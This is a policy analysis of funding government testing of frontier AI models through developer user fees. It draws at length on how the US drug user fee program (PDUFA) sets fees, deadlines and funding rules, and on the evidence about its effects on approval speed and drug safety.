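# Developer fees as a way to fund government testing of frontier AI models

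## What is a developer user fee, and what testing would it pay for?

A user fee is a charge that a government body collects from the firms it serves or regulates to fund that work. Drug companies pay such fees to the US Food and Drug Administration under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), and the money helps pay the staff who review new medicines. Under a developer user fee, the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as developers, would pay a government body to test those models for dangerous abilities. Governments already do this testing, mostly at taxpayers' expense, and developers take part voluntarily.

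Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Laws often define them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model, for example more than 10^26. In the United States, the main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, though FedScoop reported that its main role stayed much the same. It officially became CAISSI in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Most writing about it predates that order and uses the older abbreviation. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance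 Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have since set up similar bodies.

### What the testers do

In a pre-release test, a developer gives government staff access to a model before the public can use it. The staff then give the model tasks that stand in for harmful activities. In a cybersecurity test, for example, the model might have to find a software flaw and write code that exploits it. Staff run each task many times because a model that fails once may succeed on a later attempt. They then compare the scores with those of earlier models or with a threshold.

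Testing for biological weapons risk needs a different approach, since testers can't let a model finish the real task. They instead measure "uplift", the amount by which a model's help improves a person's performance. One way is to give one group of people the model and another group only ordinary sources, such as a search engine, and compare how far each group gets on a harmless substitute task. Evaluators are still settling their methods. On November 24, 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on a draft about them.

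Developers frequently give testers a version of the model with its safeguards weakened or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They do this because a released model will normally refuse to help with an attack on a power grid, and testers learn little from the refusal about what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

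Testing continues after release because developers update their models and users find new ways to apply them, which can make early results out of date. Testers also examine models whose developers have signed no agreement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted that CAISI has published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI could do this without DeepSeek's cooperation because anyone can download the company's models. No developer asked for that evaluation, so a fee on developers who request tests would not have paid for it.

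### What the work consumes

A testing body mainly needs people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff AISI's most critical asset, and they credit the institute with drawing skilled people into government even though it pays less than the private sector. But developers want to hire the same specialists. An evaluator must understand how models behave and also know enough about hacking or biology to judge whether an answer would work in practice, and few people have both kinds of knowledge.

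Testing also requires computing power. A test of an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, may involve hundreds of runs, each lasting hours. Those runs need processors whether the developer serves the model from its own data center or the government runs a copy. Testing for national security risks also requires secure buildings and networks, and staff with security clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends certain federally funded research centers as assessors partly because they already have the secure facilities and technical staff needed.

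AISI also built a testing framework called Inspect and gave it away, and other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect sustained support for the tool to lower costs considerably for new firms in the field.

Few of these costs depend on how many models are being tested. A team, a secure room and a software framework cost about the same in a month with no new models as in a month with three. A testing body that was paid only when a model arrived would struggle to keep its specialists between tests.

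### Where testing stood at the end of 2026

CAISI's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI entered the first ones in 2024 and now work under updated terms. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Any change a developer makes to a model in response to a test is also voluntary.

Trump opened a second channel on June 2, 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The departments also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can give the government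 access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organizations that get the model early to strengthen their defenses. The public launch may come later.

A draft from May allowed up to 90 days for this window, while some in the industry pressed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The signed order rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Agencies must carry out the order "subject to the availability of appropriations", which means with whatever funds Congress votes. The order includes no fee, and the only cost it assigns to a particular department is that of publishing the order itself.

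White House officials said on August 3 that they had finished the framework. Its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework as a whole is not, but the White House did not publish it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The document was still not public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some of the companies being tested have therefore seen terms that the public has not, and outsiders cannot estimate how much testing the government plans to do or what it would cost.

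The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. The order covers only cyber capabilities, and leaves biological and other risks to CAISI's agreements and to the developers.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI as a center with $10 million a year and no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the center's management had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could lead the center to soften its findings in deference to the industry. Other observers think closeness to the president might bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. OpenAI, which might have to pay a developer fee, has asked policymakers to give the center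 more funding and support.

In Britain, AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget but no legal power to demand access to a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but note that this testing depends on developers' goodwill. That dependence became a problem in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) treated the reversal as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. More money would not have helped AISI during those 17 days, because a fee can pay for staff and computers, but access to models requires consent or a law.

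### Three ways to pay

Suppose a test costs one dollar. In the first arrangement, the dollar comes from general taxes. It enters the Treasury, Congress appropriates it to the Commerce Department, and CAISI spends it on an evaluator's salary. Congress can appropriate less, and officials above CAISI in the administration can request less or redirect the money. The developer has no control over the money, but it can refuse to provide the model as long as testing is voluntary. The government chooses the tester, receives the result, usually shares it with the developer, and decides whether to publish it.

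This can work even if the testers are not government employees. The research centers that the Federation of American Scientists has in mind, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, are outside organizations that rely on federal contracts for income. Their agreements with the government restrict other work, so they do not depend on developers' money.

A compulsory fee is money that developers must by law pay to the government. The government still picks the tester and reads the result first, but who can cut off the money changes. A single developer cannot lawfully refuse to pay, but the legislature can cap the fee or let it expire, and the industry as a whole can lobby for either. If the fee law needs periodic renewal, as PDUFA does every five years, the companies that pay have a regular chance to ask for something in return. The wording of the law determines whether the testing body can spend its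 fees without a further vote.

Under direct payment, the developer hires and pays a private evaluator itself, and the government takes no part in the transaction. The developer can withhold the money by hiring nobody, or by not hiring the same evaluator again. It also chooses the evaluator and receives the results, which the public may see only if the contract allows. A law that requires an audit forces the developer to hire somebody, but the developer can still choose whom. In late September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made a commitment at the White House that included independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism to enforce it. Unless some other arrangement emerges, the companies will presumably select and pay those auditors themselves.

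The industry pays in both of the last two arrangements, but they differ in who employs the tester. A developer can drop an evaluator it hires under contract, whereas any pressure it puts on a government evaluator with a fee-funded salary has to come through the legislature or the head of the agency. That pressure is weaker in any individual case, though it may be considerable over the life of a program.

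### Fees, assessments and taxes

In the simplest form of compulsory fee, a developer pays roughly the cost of testing each model when it submits the model. If a test costs $2 million, a developer that submits three models in a year pays $6 million, and one that submits none pays nothing.

An assessment is a periodic charge, usually annual, on every covered firm, whether or not the firm asks for a service. The government typically divides the cost of the whole program among the firms in proportion to some measure of size, such as revenue. If the program costs $40 million and is divided by revenue, a developer that earns half of the covered firms' combined revenue owes $20 million, even in a year when it releases no model.

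While testing remains voluntary, a charge for each test discourages developers from taking part, because they can avoid it by not submitting their models. An assessment removes that incentive, since a developer owes it whether or not it submits a model. It also suits the costs of testing better, because most of them continue between models, and it can pay for work that no developer requests, such as the DeepSeek evaluation. However, a developer that pays an assessment and never submits a model will reasonably ask what it is paying for.

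A tax differs from both because the legislature imposes it to raise revenue. The money normally goes into the general treasury, and taxpayers have no claim to have it spent on anything connected with their payment. A special tax on AI companies would make the industry contribute more, but CAISI would still have to compete for its share in the yearly budget. A user fee is meant to fund work connected with the companies that pay it. This can give the testing body a steadier income, and it also gives developers a reason to take an interest in how that body works.

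The central question is whether developer fees can fund enough testing capacity without giving developers influence over the results. An agency that relies on fees might agree to deadlines that are too short for careful work, or hesitate to publish a finding shortly before its fee law comes up for renewal. Tax funding does not guarantee independence either. CAISI stopped publishing its reports while it was funded by appropriations.

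## How do the US drug user fees work?

Congress passed PDUFA in October 1992 because the FDA had too few reviewers for the applications it received. Reviews took more than 29 months on average, and 70% of new medicines were approved in another country first. Those figures come from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter in which the business federation urges Congress to renew the law.

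Patients and companies both wanted faster decisions. AIDS activists had protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988 to demand earlier access to treatments. Drug companies lose sales each month a drug is under review, usually while its patent is running. But they had resisted earlier fee proposals because they feared the government would take the money and cut the FDA's tax funding by the same amount. Under the bargain in the 1992 act, companies would pay fees, and the FDA would hire reviewers beyond those Congress already funded and commit to deadlines. The act would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

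The program began small. According to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, the forecast for the first five years was $327 million. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* puts actual collections at about $329 million for that period and at $5.3 billion for the five years to 2022. In 2025 fees paid for 77% of the $1.76 billion that the agency spent on reviewing drugs. (All years here are federal fiscal years, which begin on October 1 of the year before.)

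### What companies pay

The original act charged fees on applications, manufacturing plants and marketed products. Since the 2017 renewal, companies have paid only an application fee, due when they ask the FDA to approve a drug, and a yearly program fee for each approved prescription product they sell. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists the 2027 rates as $4,600,753 for an application that needs clinical data on safety or effectiveness, half that for one that doesn't, and $416,857 for the program fee. Each strength of a drug counts as a separate product, but a company pays at most five program fees a year, or about $2.1 million, for the products in one approved application. It pays no program fee for a product that has a pharmaceutical equivalent on the FDA's list, which is usually the case once generic copies arrive.

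By law, 80% of the yearly revenue target comes from program fees and 20% from application fees. The program fee is an assessment, so PDUFA looks less like a charge for each test than its headline price of $4.6 million suggests. The FDA, which describes the fees as "not a fee for service," pools the money and spends it on drug review as a whole, so an applicant's payment does not buy hours of work on its own application.

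The yearly program fees also make the FDA's income steadier, because the number of applications varies. The FDA counts applications in "full application equivalents", with an application that needs no clinical data counting as half. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of fee-paying equivalents ranged from 45 to 81 a year. In 2024, application fees brought in 25% less than the agency had planned, but program fees brought in 6% more, and total collections fell short by only 0.12%.

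Many applicants pay nothing. A small business can ask for a waiver on its first drug application. The FDA can also waive or reduce a fee to protect public health, or where the fee would be a significant barrier to innovation. Drugs for rare diseases, known as orphan drugs, are exempt from the application fee unless the company also wants approval for a more common condition. In 2025, the equivalent of 51 full applications were exempt or had their fees waived, and 68 paid. Orphan drugs made up 39 of the 51 and small businesses 10. The FDA sets the total it will collect each year before dividing it among companies, so every exemption it expects to grant raises the fee for those that pay.

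A company gets back 75% of its fee if the FDA refuses to accept its application for review, or if the company withdraws the application before the FDA accepts it.

### From the revenue target to one fee

The FDA does not begin with the cost of reviewing a drug. It begins with a revenue target for the whole program, which it builds up from a formula in the law, and then divides the target among the companies it expects to pay. It publishes the resulting fees in the Federal Register 60 days before the year begins. The latest year with full accounts is 2025, and the FDA's figures for it show each step:

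| Step in the 2025 calculation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base, carried over from 2024 | $1,358,764,346 |
| Inflation (4.1167%) | $55,936,252 |
| Hiring and retention of specialists | $4,000,000 |
| Forecast growth in workload | $1,522,700 |
| New positions promised in the 2022 renewal | $14,154,169 |
| Top-up of the operating reserve | $5,007,412 |
| Other direct costs of new initiatives | $39,355,553 |
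| **Revenue target, rounded** | **$1,478,740,000** |

Inflation accounts for the largest increase. To calculate it, the FDA uses the change in its average pay and benefits for staff costs and the change in consumer prices for other costs. The law sets the amounts for specialist hiring and new positions. The workload adjustment comes from a forecast of how many submissions companies will make.

The reserve is meant to keep reviewers working if fees arrive late or Congress fails to pass a budget. In 2025 the FDA had to plan for a reserve of 10 to 14 weeks' operating costs. Ten weeks came to $275.8 million, and the agency expected to have $270.8 million, so it added the $5 million difference to the target. If it had expected to have more than 14 weeks' worth, it would have had to lower the fees.

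Application fees had to supply a fifth of the target, or $295,748,000. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) set the full application fee at $4,310,002, which implies about 68.6 paying applications:

$295,748,000 ÷ 68.619 ≈ $4,310,002

The forecast was close. Companies paid $293 million in fees for the equivalent of 68 full applications. Program fees fell 5% short of their $1.18 billion share.

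The weak point in this method is that the FDA has to estimate the number of payers. It averages the counts from past years, and an error in that average makes the fee too high or too low. Citeline's *How Math Errors May Have Cost US FDA Millions In PDUFA Fees* reported that the agency had left refunds out of the payer counts it used to set its 2023 and 2024 rates, so it had counted too many payers and charged each too little. For 2027, the FDA used a ten-year average, according to Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026).

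All the adjustments except the reserve top-up and the other direct costs also carry over into the following year's base. The base rose about 21%, from $1.26 billion in 2024 to $1.52 billion in 2027, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Both drug fees still fell slightly for 2027, so a company cannot judge the program's size from its own bill.

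Higher fee revenue does not always lead to more staff. The FDA's main drug center created four reviewer positions with workload money and had filled one by the end of 2025. The agency's overall spending of fee money that year was about 8% below its revenue target.

### The deadlines

In return for the fees, the FDA accepts performance goals, which are set out in a commitment letter that accompanies the law. The current letter is *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*. The best-known goals are to act on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within 6 months. Priority review is for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition.

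If a drug's active ingredient is new to the US market, the FDA first has 60 days to check that the application is complete enough to review. The 10-month goal for standard applications and the 6-month goal for priority ones run from the end of that period, so they fall 12 and 8 months after submission. For other drugs, the 10 or 6 months start when the FDA receives the application. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce puts today's median approval times at 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. A typical approval therefore comes at about the deadline, which raises the question of how the deadlines affect the FDA's decisions.

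The FDA can meet a goal either by approving the drug or by sending a "complete response letter", which lists the problems that prevent approval. The company can then fix them and resubmit, normally without paying again, and a new review begins. Reviewers can therefore keep to the timetable when they still have doubts about a drug. Companies complain about these letters because even one sent on time can delay a drug by many months.

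Missing a goal has few immediate consequences for the FDA. The drug is not approved by default, the company gets no refund, and the review continues. If a company submits a major amendment late in the review, the FDA can extend the date by three months. The agency can also miss some dates and still meet its commitment, because the target is to meet 90% of them. The pressure to be on time comes from the FDA's annual reports to Congress, from companies that can raise a poor record when they negotiate the next renewal, and from investors and patients who know when a decision is due.

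### The rule against replacing tax money

The companies had feared that the fees would displace tax funding. To prevent this, the law sets three conditions, which officials call "triggers". The FDA must meet all three every year before it can keep and spend the money.

The first concerns the whole agency. Congress must appropriate at least as much for the FDA's salaries and expenses as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation, or the FDA has to refund the fees. In 2025 the minimum was $1.59 billion, and Congress appropriated $3.52 billion.

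The second condition is that Congress must authorize the collection of the fees in its annual appropriations act, so a five-year fee law is not enough by itself. In seven of the years between 1998 and 2009, the FDA collected more than the appropriations acts had specified, and it still holds $78.9 million that it may not be able to spend. Newer acts also appropriate any excess. This provision mattered in 2025, when Congress extended the previous year's budget, including a fee figure $57 million below the new target.

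The third condition applies only to drug review. The FDA must spend at least as much tax money on it as it did in 1997, which was $148 million, again adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices had risen by a factor of 1.94, so the minimum for 2025 was about $288 million, and the agency spent $399 million.

These rules stop Congress from using the fees to replace tax funding entirely, but they still allow large cuts. The minimum rises with prices, but not with the number or difficulty of applications. Congress could have cut $111 million of tax money from drug review in 2025, more than a quarter of the total, and the FDA would still have met the condition. The rules also don't stop fees from growing faster than appropriations. Across all FDA programs, fee revenue rose by more than 30% between 2021 and 2026, while appropriated funding rose by about 2%, according to the Congressional Research Service's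 *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget*.

### What the money may buy

The FDA may spend PDUFA fees only on what the law calls the "process for the review of human drug applications". The fees can pay for meetings with companies before they apply, inspections of factories named in a pending application, guidance documents, research connected with review, computers, and the collection of the fees. They cannot pay for work on generic drugs, checks on most advertising for drugs already on sale, or routine factory inspections unrelated to an application. Staff record how they spend their hours, and the fees cover salaries only for the time spent on permitted work.

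For the first ten years, the fees could fund little work after a drug was approved. But some side effects are too rare to appear in a trial with a few thousand patients and are discovered only after many more people have taken the drug. Faster, fee-funded reviews would bring more drugs to market sooner, while the staff who watched for harm afterwards had to rely on tax funding.

When Congress renewed the fees in 2002, it let the FDA use them to monitor newly approved drugs for their first two years on the market, or three years for drugs with greater risks. In 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and the FDA was heavily criticized for its handling of drug safety. The 2007 renewal removed the time limit and added $225 million in fees over five years for safety work.

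The law now lets the FDA use fees to collect reports of side effects, analyze outside databases, and enforce certain safety conditions it attaches to approvals. In 2025 the agency spent $10 million of PDUFA money on Sentinel, a system that searches health data for signs of harm from drugs already in use. That was less than 1% of the fee money it spent, although Sentinel is only one part of its safety work.

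### How the other programs differ

The FDA runs similar fee programs for generic drugs, for biosimilars (close copies of medicines made from living cells) and for medical devices. All of them combine negotiated goals with a revenue target, but they divide the bill differently. RAPS gives these figures for 2027:

| Program | Base revenue before yearly adjustments | Fee for a full application |
|---|---|---|
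| New drugs | $1,515 million | $4,600,753 |
| Generic drugs | $671 million | $375,684 |
| Medical devices | $418 million | $636,732 |
| Biosimilars | $59 million | $1,124,936 |

The generic drug program charges firms a yearly fee based on how many approved generics they own. Large firms pay $1,927,291, medium firms pay 40% of that, and small firms pay 10%. Factories pay a separate yearly fee, so the program also collects money from firms that make ingredients and never submit an application. The factory fee is $15,000 higher for factories outside the United States.

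Biosimilar companies start paying fees before they apply for approval. A company that joins the development program pays $10,000 a year, which entitles it to meetings with FDA staff while it is still testing the product. The agency expected to collect these fees for 178 products in 2027. The fees bring in little money, but they spread the cost over the period when the FDA gives advice.

Medical device fees vary with the type of submission. The full fee, for a high-risk device, is $636,732. The fee for a device that closely resembles one already on the market, which gets a simpler review, is $28,653. Small businesses pay a quarter of either amount. Under the 2022 renewal, the FDA can also collect additional device fees in later years if it has met certain goals, an arrangement the new-drug program doesn't have.

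### The renewal every five years

The text of a PDUFA renewal is largely settled before it reaches Congress. The law requires the FDA to begin with a public meeting. Agency staff then negotiate with drug industry representatives over the goals, the formula and the new work that fees will fund. Meanwhile, they consult separately with patients, consumer groups, health professionals and academics. *Prescription Drug User Fee Act Stakeholder Consultation Meetings* (2025) is the FDA's invitation to those consultations for the current round. The results go into a draft commitment letter. After public comment, the administration sends Congress the letter and its proposed changes to the law. Congress can amend the package, pass it or let the program lapse.

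The letter that sent the most recent fee deal to the Senate says the performance goals came from consultation between the FDA and "representatives of regulated industry" (Congressional Record, 2022). The president signed the renewal on September 30, 2022, the day the old law expired.

The renewal deadline puts pressure on everyone involved, because fees pay most of the reviewers' salaries. When earlier renewals ran late, the FDA prepared layoff notices for thousands of reviewers, according to BIO. Even a short delay can do damage if experienced staff leave for more secure jobs. Companies with applications under review have as much reason to fear a lapse as the agency does, so neither side gains much from abandoning negotiations.

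The current law expires on September 30, 2027. Brossi, Werner and Klock (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, note that the generic, biosimilar and device programs expire on the same day. Talks on the next drug agreement, PDUFA VIII, began in November 2025, after a public meeting that July. The FDA and industry split into groups on subjects such as finance, manufacturing and safety after approval. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists more than 50 sessions with industry up to early January 2026 and three with other stakeholders.

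The finance group negotiated the details of the formula. In March, for example, the FDA told the industry it could accept a change in the order of two adjustments, RAPS's *PDUFA VIII* reported. The technical talks were over by mid-May, according to the American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup*, which called the package "more evolutionary than revolutionary".

The FDA published the draft letter on August 14, 2026. It keeps the existing review deadlines (BIO, *What's New in PDUFA VIII*, 2026). Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes the main additions. Many applications fail at first because of problems at a factory rather than with the drug, so companies would get new meetings with the FDA before and after inspections. The agency could extend a deadline once, by three months, to let a company fix the problems inspectors found. An outside contractor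 would study why applications fail in their first review.

The proposed fee changes are not in the letter and need legislation. An application would cost half as much if it included data from at least one early-stage trial in the United States that began after October 1, 2027. Only companies organized in the United States could claim the small-business waiver. A company that had been exempt from the application fee because its drug treated a rare disease would pay half the full fee when it first sought approval for a common disease. The administration wants to use the first two changes, which have little to do with the cost of review, to draw drug development to the United States. Fees can serve this purpose because they can favor some applicants at the expense of others.

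Patient and consumer groups asked whether the public would see the proposed legal text as well as the letter. The FDA replied that it would consider publishing the text, which would depart from its usual practice.

The agency held its public meeting on the draft in September, and the comment period closed on October 16. Next, the administration is to send a final package to Congress, where Democrats won control of both houses in November. An FDA official said just after the elections that the result was unlikely to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, however, listed the renewal among the matters that the new Congress might influence.

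## Did the fees speed up drug review, and did safety suffer?

The FDA approved new drugs much faster in the decade after 1992, and most researchers credit PDUFA with a large part of the gain. They disagree about safety. The act changed three things at once: the FDA had more money for reviewers, the reviewers had deadlines, and drug companies supplied part of the money. Any of these could have made reviews faster or less careful. This matters for AI testing because a legislature could adopt one change without the others, for example by paying for more testers out of taxes.

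### How much faster approvals became

In *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared approval times across the first nine years of fees. The median time from submission to approval fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001 for standard drugs, and from 21 months to 6 for priority drugs. Almost all of the drop for priority drugs came by 1995. Over the nine years, the FDA's review staff grew from about 1,300 full-time posts to 2,300.

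The improvement was uneven. Standard drugs with a new active ingredient took a median of 13 months in 1998 but 20 months in 2000 and 2001. Times for biologics, medicines made from living cells, rose from 15 months in 1993 to 32 in 1995, fell to 12 in 1997 and had risen to 22 by 2001. The FDA approved few biologics each year, so a few difficult applications could change the median a lot.

Approvals slowed partly because reviewers could meet a deadline by sending back a list of problems instead of an approval, which led to another round of review. In 1998 the FDA approved 54% of successful standard applications in the first round. By 2001 that share had fallen to 37%, while the share needing three rounds had risen from 12% to 27%. Both the FDA and the industry acknowledged to GAO that applications were going through more rounds so that the agency could meet its goals.

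Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, found that the FDA generally met its goal of answering 90% of applications within 12 months, but only 14% of the standard drugs approved under the first act were approved in that time.

Approvals have since become even faster. The median review time for new drugs was 11.7 months in 2024, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*, though it had been rising slowly.

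### How much PDUFA contributed

Approval times were already falling before 1992, so a simple before-and-after comparison gives PDUFA too much credit. Berndt and colleagues tried to separate the two using 662 drugs that companies submitted from late 1979 onward, 321 of them before the fees and 341 after. In simplified form, their model was:

log(approval time) = a + b₁ × (years since 1979) + b₂ × (years into PDUFA I) + b₃ × (years into PDUFA II) + drug characteristics

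The first coefficient, b₁, measures the underlying trend. The next two measure any extra yearly change under the original act and under the 1997 renewal. The equation includes drug characteristics, such as priority status, disease type, and whether the company was American, because a change in the mix of drugs could also change the average.

Approval times fell by 1.7% a year on the underlying trend, by a further 7.6% a year under the first PDUFA act, and by a further 3.6% a year under the second. In the model, the average approval time fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002, but would have fallen only to 20.4 without PDUFA. PDUFA therefore accounts for 6.2 of the 10 months saved, or 62%. Most of that came before 1997, which the researchers attribute to the FDA making the easiest improvements first.

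This estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued at the same rate, but the data don't measure that rate precisely. The study's standard error gives a plausible range of about 0.1% to 3.3% a year. At 3.3%, the average would have fallen to about 17 months by 2002 without fees, and PDUFA would account for roughly a quarter of the gain. The trend may also have steepened for other reasons, such as pressure from AIDS activists and the separate accelerated approval program for serious diseases that the FDA began in 1992. Because PDUFA covered all new drugs at once, researchers can't estimate the effect of these other changes from a comparable group outside it.

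ITIF, a technology policy think tank, still cites the two-thirds estimate in its case for renewing the fees, *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). Most of the wait for a new drug comes before FDA review, while the company tests the drug in people, and Berndt and colleagues found that the fees had no appreciable effect on the length of that stage. AJMC's *Faster Drug Approvals, Weaker Data*, which reports on a 2020 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, puts testing and review together at about eight years, the same as in the 1980s.

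### Staff numbers and the source of the money

If drug review sped up because the FDA had more reviewers, taxes could also have paid for them. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) examined 843 applications that companies submitted between 1977 and 2000. Review times shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 additional FDA staff, and the amount of funding appeared to matter much more than its source. The FDA had begun adding staff about five years before PDUFA, according to HealthDay's *Drug Company Fees to FDA Don't Buy Special Treatment*, so the study covers staff growth funded by taxpayers as well as by companies.

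The figure of 3.3 months can't hold for large staff increases. It would imply that the roughly 1,000 posts the FDA added under PDUFA saved 33 months, more than the average approval time in 1991. Either each extra reviewer helped less than the one before, or other changes also made reviews faster while staff numbers were rising.

Deadlines are an obvious possible explanation for the faster reviews. The Cato Institute's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*, an article by the economist Mary Olson, notes that there was little evidence that budget changes affected review speed before the fees. It gives two other explanations from policy experts: the fees gave the agency new reasons to work quickly, or politicians used their control over its funding to make it do so.

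The departure of thousands of FDA staff in 2025 offered a rough test of whether review speed depends only on the number of staff. In April, The FDA Law Blog's *Reports Document FDA Review Delays* (2025) relayed press accounts of a backlog caused by departures among senior officials. But reviewers met nearly all their deadlines for the 53 new drugs and biologics approved that year, according to an Endpoints News analysis described in The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026). However, a count of approved drugs leaves out any that were still waiting, and a year is too short to show whether the reviews were as careful as before.

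An agency under deadline pressure can also take time from other work. GAO found that the FDA was doing this around 2000. The FDA encouraged reviewers to spend about 20 days a year on training, but biologics reviewers averaged 12, and officials said that reviewers were giving up training to meet the goals. The FDA was also losing 10.5% of its medical officers each year, about twice the rate at the National Institutes of Health. Meetings with companies took a growing share of the remaining reviewers' time, and a single comprehensive meeting could take 125 to 545 staff hours.

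Work outside drug review suffered more. Between 1992 and 2000 the FDA cut the staff for everything else, including food safety and medical devices, from 7,736 full-time posts to 6,571. One reason was the rule that the FDA spend a minimum amount of tax money on drug review. The FDA couldn't calculate its spending exactly until the year was over, so in most years it spent 3% to 10% more than the minimum to be safe. Congress also failed to fund about $250 million in mandatory pay raises, which the FDA covered by leaving posts empty in the programs without fees. It inspected fewer medical device manufacturers as a result. Studies of drug safety don't measure any harm these cuts may have caused.

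### Drugs withdrawn from the market

Withdrawals are the most visible sign that the FDA approved a drug it should have rejected. GAO compared drugs with new active ingredients that the agency approved in the eight years before and after PDUFA:

| Approved in | Drugs approved | Later withdrawn for safety | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1992 | 193 | 6 | 3.10% |
| 1993–2000 | 259 | 9 | 3.47% |

One fewer withdrawal in the second eight-year period would have made the two withdrawal rates equal. The increase was larger between four-year periods, from 1.56% for drugs approved in 1993–1996 to 5.34% for those approved in 1997–2000. The FDA objected that the eight-year comparison showed no real increase and that the four-year figures were based on very few withdrawals, but GAO kept both comparisons.

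In *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate*, Lurie (2002) took the figures as support for the consumer group Public Citizen's long-standing criticism of the fees. He added that FDA physicians surveyed by the group in 1998 had opposed 27 drugs that the agency approved anyway in the previous three years. The survey is evidence of disagreement inside the FDA, but it doesn't establish that the physicians were right or that deadlines led to the approvals.

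Much of the jump after 1996 comes from 1997 alone. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) lists nine drugs that companies submitted under PDUFA and that later left the market for safety reasons. The FDA approved five of them in 1997, including the diabetes drug troglitazone and the cholesterol drug cerivastatin. Companies had submitted all five by the end of 1996, so the tighter deadlines in the 1997 renewal can't explain that cluster.

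GAO's method also tended to undercount withdrawals of recent drugs, because a drug approved in 2000 was tracked for only months. The count missed the withdrawal of Vioxx, which came five years after the drug's approval. Philipson and colleagues allowed for this by following each drug from its launch and comparing the share still on sale after the same number of years. They found no statistically significant difference between drugs from before and after PDUFA (p = 0.39), but acknowledged that withdrawals are so rare that their test could easily have missed a real change.

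Whether a drug is withdrawn also depends on what other treatments exist. Troglitazone stayed on sale despite documented deaths from liver failure until the FDA had approved safer drugs with similar benefits. The antibiotic grepafloxacin came off the market after relatively few reports of harm because doctors had plenty of alternatives. The withdrawal rate can therefore rise because better treatments have become available.

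### Boxed warnings and adverse reactions

To get more cases, researchers also looked at boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious label warnings. Frank and colleagues (2014), in *Health Affairs*, compared drugs approved before and after PDUFA over a 35-year period. According to FDAnews' *Study*, drugs approved before the act had a 21.2% chance of later receiving a boxed warning or being withdrawn, compared with 26.7% for drugs approved afterwards, over the same follow-up of up to 16 years. PharmaTimes' *Safety fears over faster US drug approvals* reports that the average approval time fell from 34 months to 16 between the two periods.

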